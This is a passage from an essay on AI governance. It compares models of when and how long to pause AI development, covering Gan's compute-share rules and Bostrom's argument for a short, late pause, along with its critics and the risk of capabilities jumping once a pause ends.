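The model is more useful for comparing types of rules. Minimum shares of compute fix the length of the delay but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares in Gan's scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models. A ceiling leaves the length of the delay uncertain. The ceiling Gan simulates causes a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity, but a 25-month delay at half that productivity, which is long enough for the rival to overtake.

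### When the delay should come

Gan also applies the rule for one more month of delay to different points in the period. Let *A* be the total hazard still ahead, *m* the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the hazard of operating the current model for that month. A short pause lowers total risk if

*mA* > *w*

At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. As AI advances, the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so a pause helps less. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing stops helping just before month 16 of the 18. This assumes that development resumes at its old pace.

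An early pause is less attractive if researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start is about month 9. Pausing immediately leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 27 percent from starting at the best time. A government that isn't sure AI companies would agree to pause later might reasonably accept the extra risk.

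### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for developing advanced AI quickly and pausing only briefly before full deployment. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

The disease in this comparison is mostly ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

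(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This compares launching now only with never launching. Once Bostrom allows waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

This is because Bostrom counts the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. Suppose AI carries a 20 percent risk, which a year of research would cut to 19 percent. The chance of success rises from 80 to 81 percent, a relative gain of 1.25 percent. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 percent chance of some other catastrophe, the year is worth it. But if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, so by Bostrom's measure they should not wait.

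He expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study. A pause of months or a few years at that point would often be worthwhile, but progress would then slow while people kept dying. Safety tests could make the length of the pause more flexible, because developers could launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it failed.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today. A foreword to the forum version explains that he set aside the goal of minimising existential risk. If future generations count, much longer delays can be justified. Bostrom also finds that, among living people, the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

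In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic expected people to cite the calculation as support for rushing, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defended studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper, but people can easily quote the 97 percent figure without its assumptions. The figure is also a poor guide to what people would accept because, as Bostrom notes, few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

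### Development that resumes too fast

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in AI development. Bostrom warns that when a long pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated progress at once, and AI could advance explosively. This would be riskier than steady progress, and people would not have had time to adapt to weaker systems. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries most about international agreements, because these could last for years and then collapse.

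In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that stops for a year and then returns to its usual shares of compute has four times as much compute for research as before, which doubles the speed of research. If the danger of an advance doesn't depend on how fast it happens, a year-long pause at the very start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it, because AI would pass through its most dangerous stages faster. But the extra speed could raise the risk if it makes each advance more dangerous, as in some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases.

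Gan's plan of learning first avoids a jump in computing power because the laboratory resumes with the same 50 units of research compute it would have used at full speed. Holding it to 50 units requires a rule that stays in force after the pause, when companies will be most eager to catch up. The rule would also have to cover better algorithms, since researchers could discover them during the pause and then make faster progress with the same 50 units. A limit on how quickly AI's capabilities may increase, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, would cover both compute and algorithms if regulators could measure those capabilities reliably.
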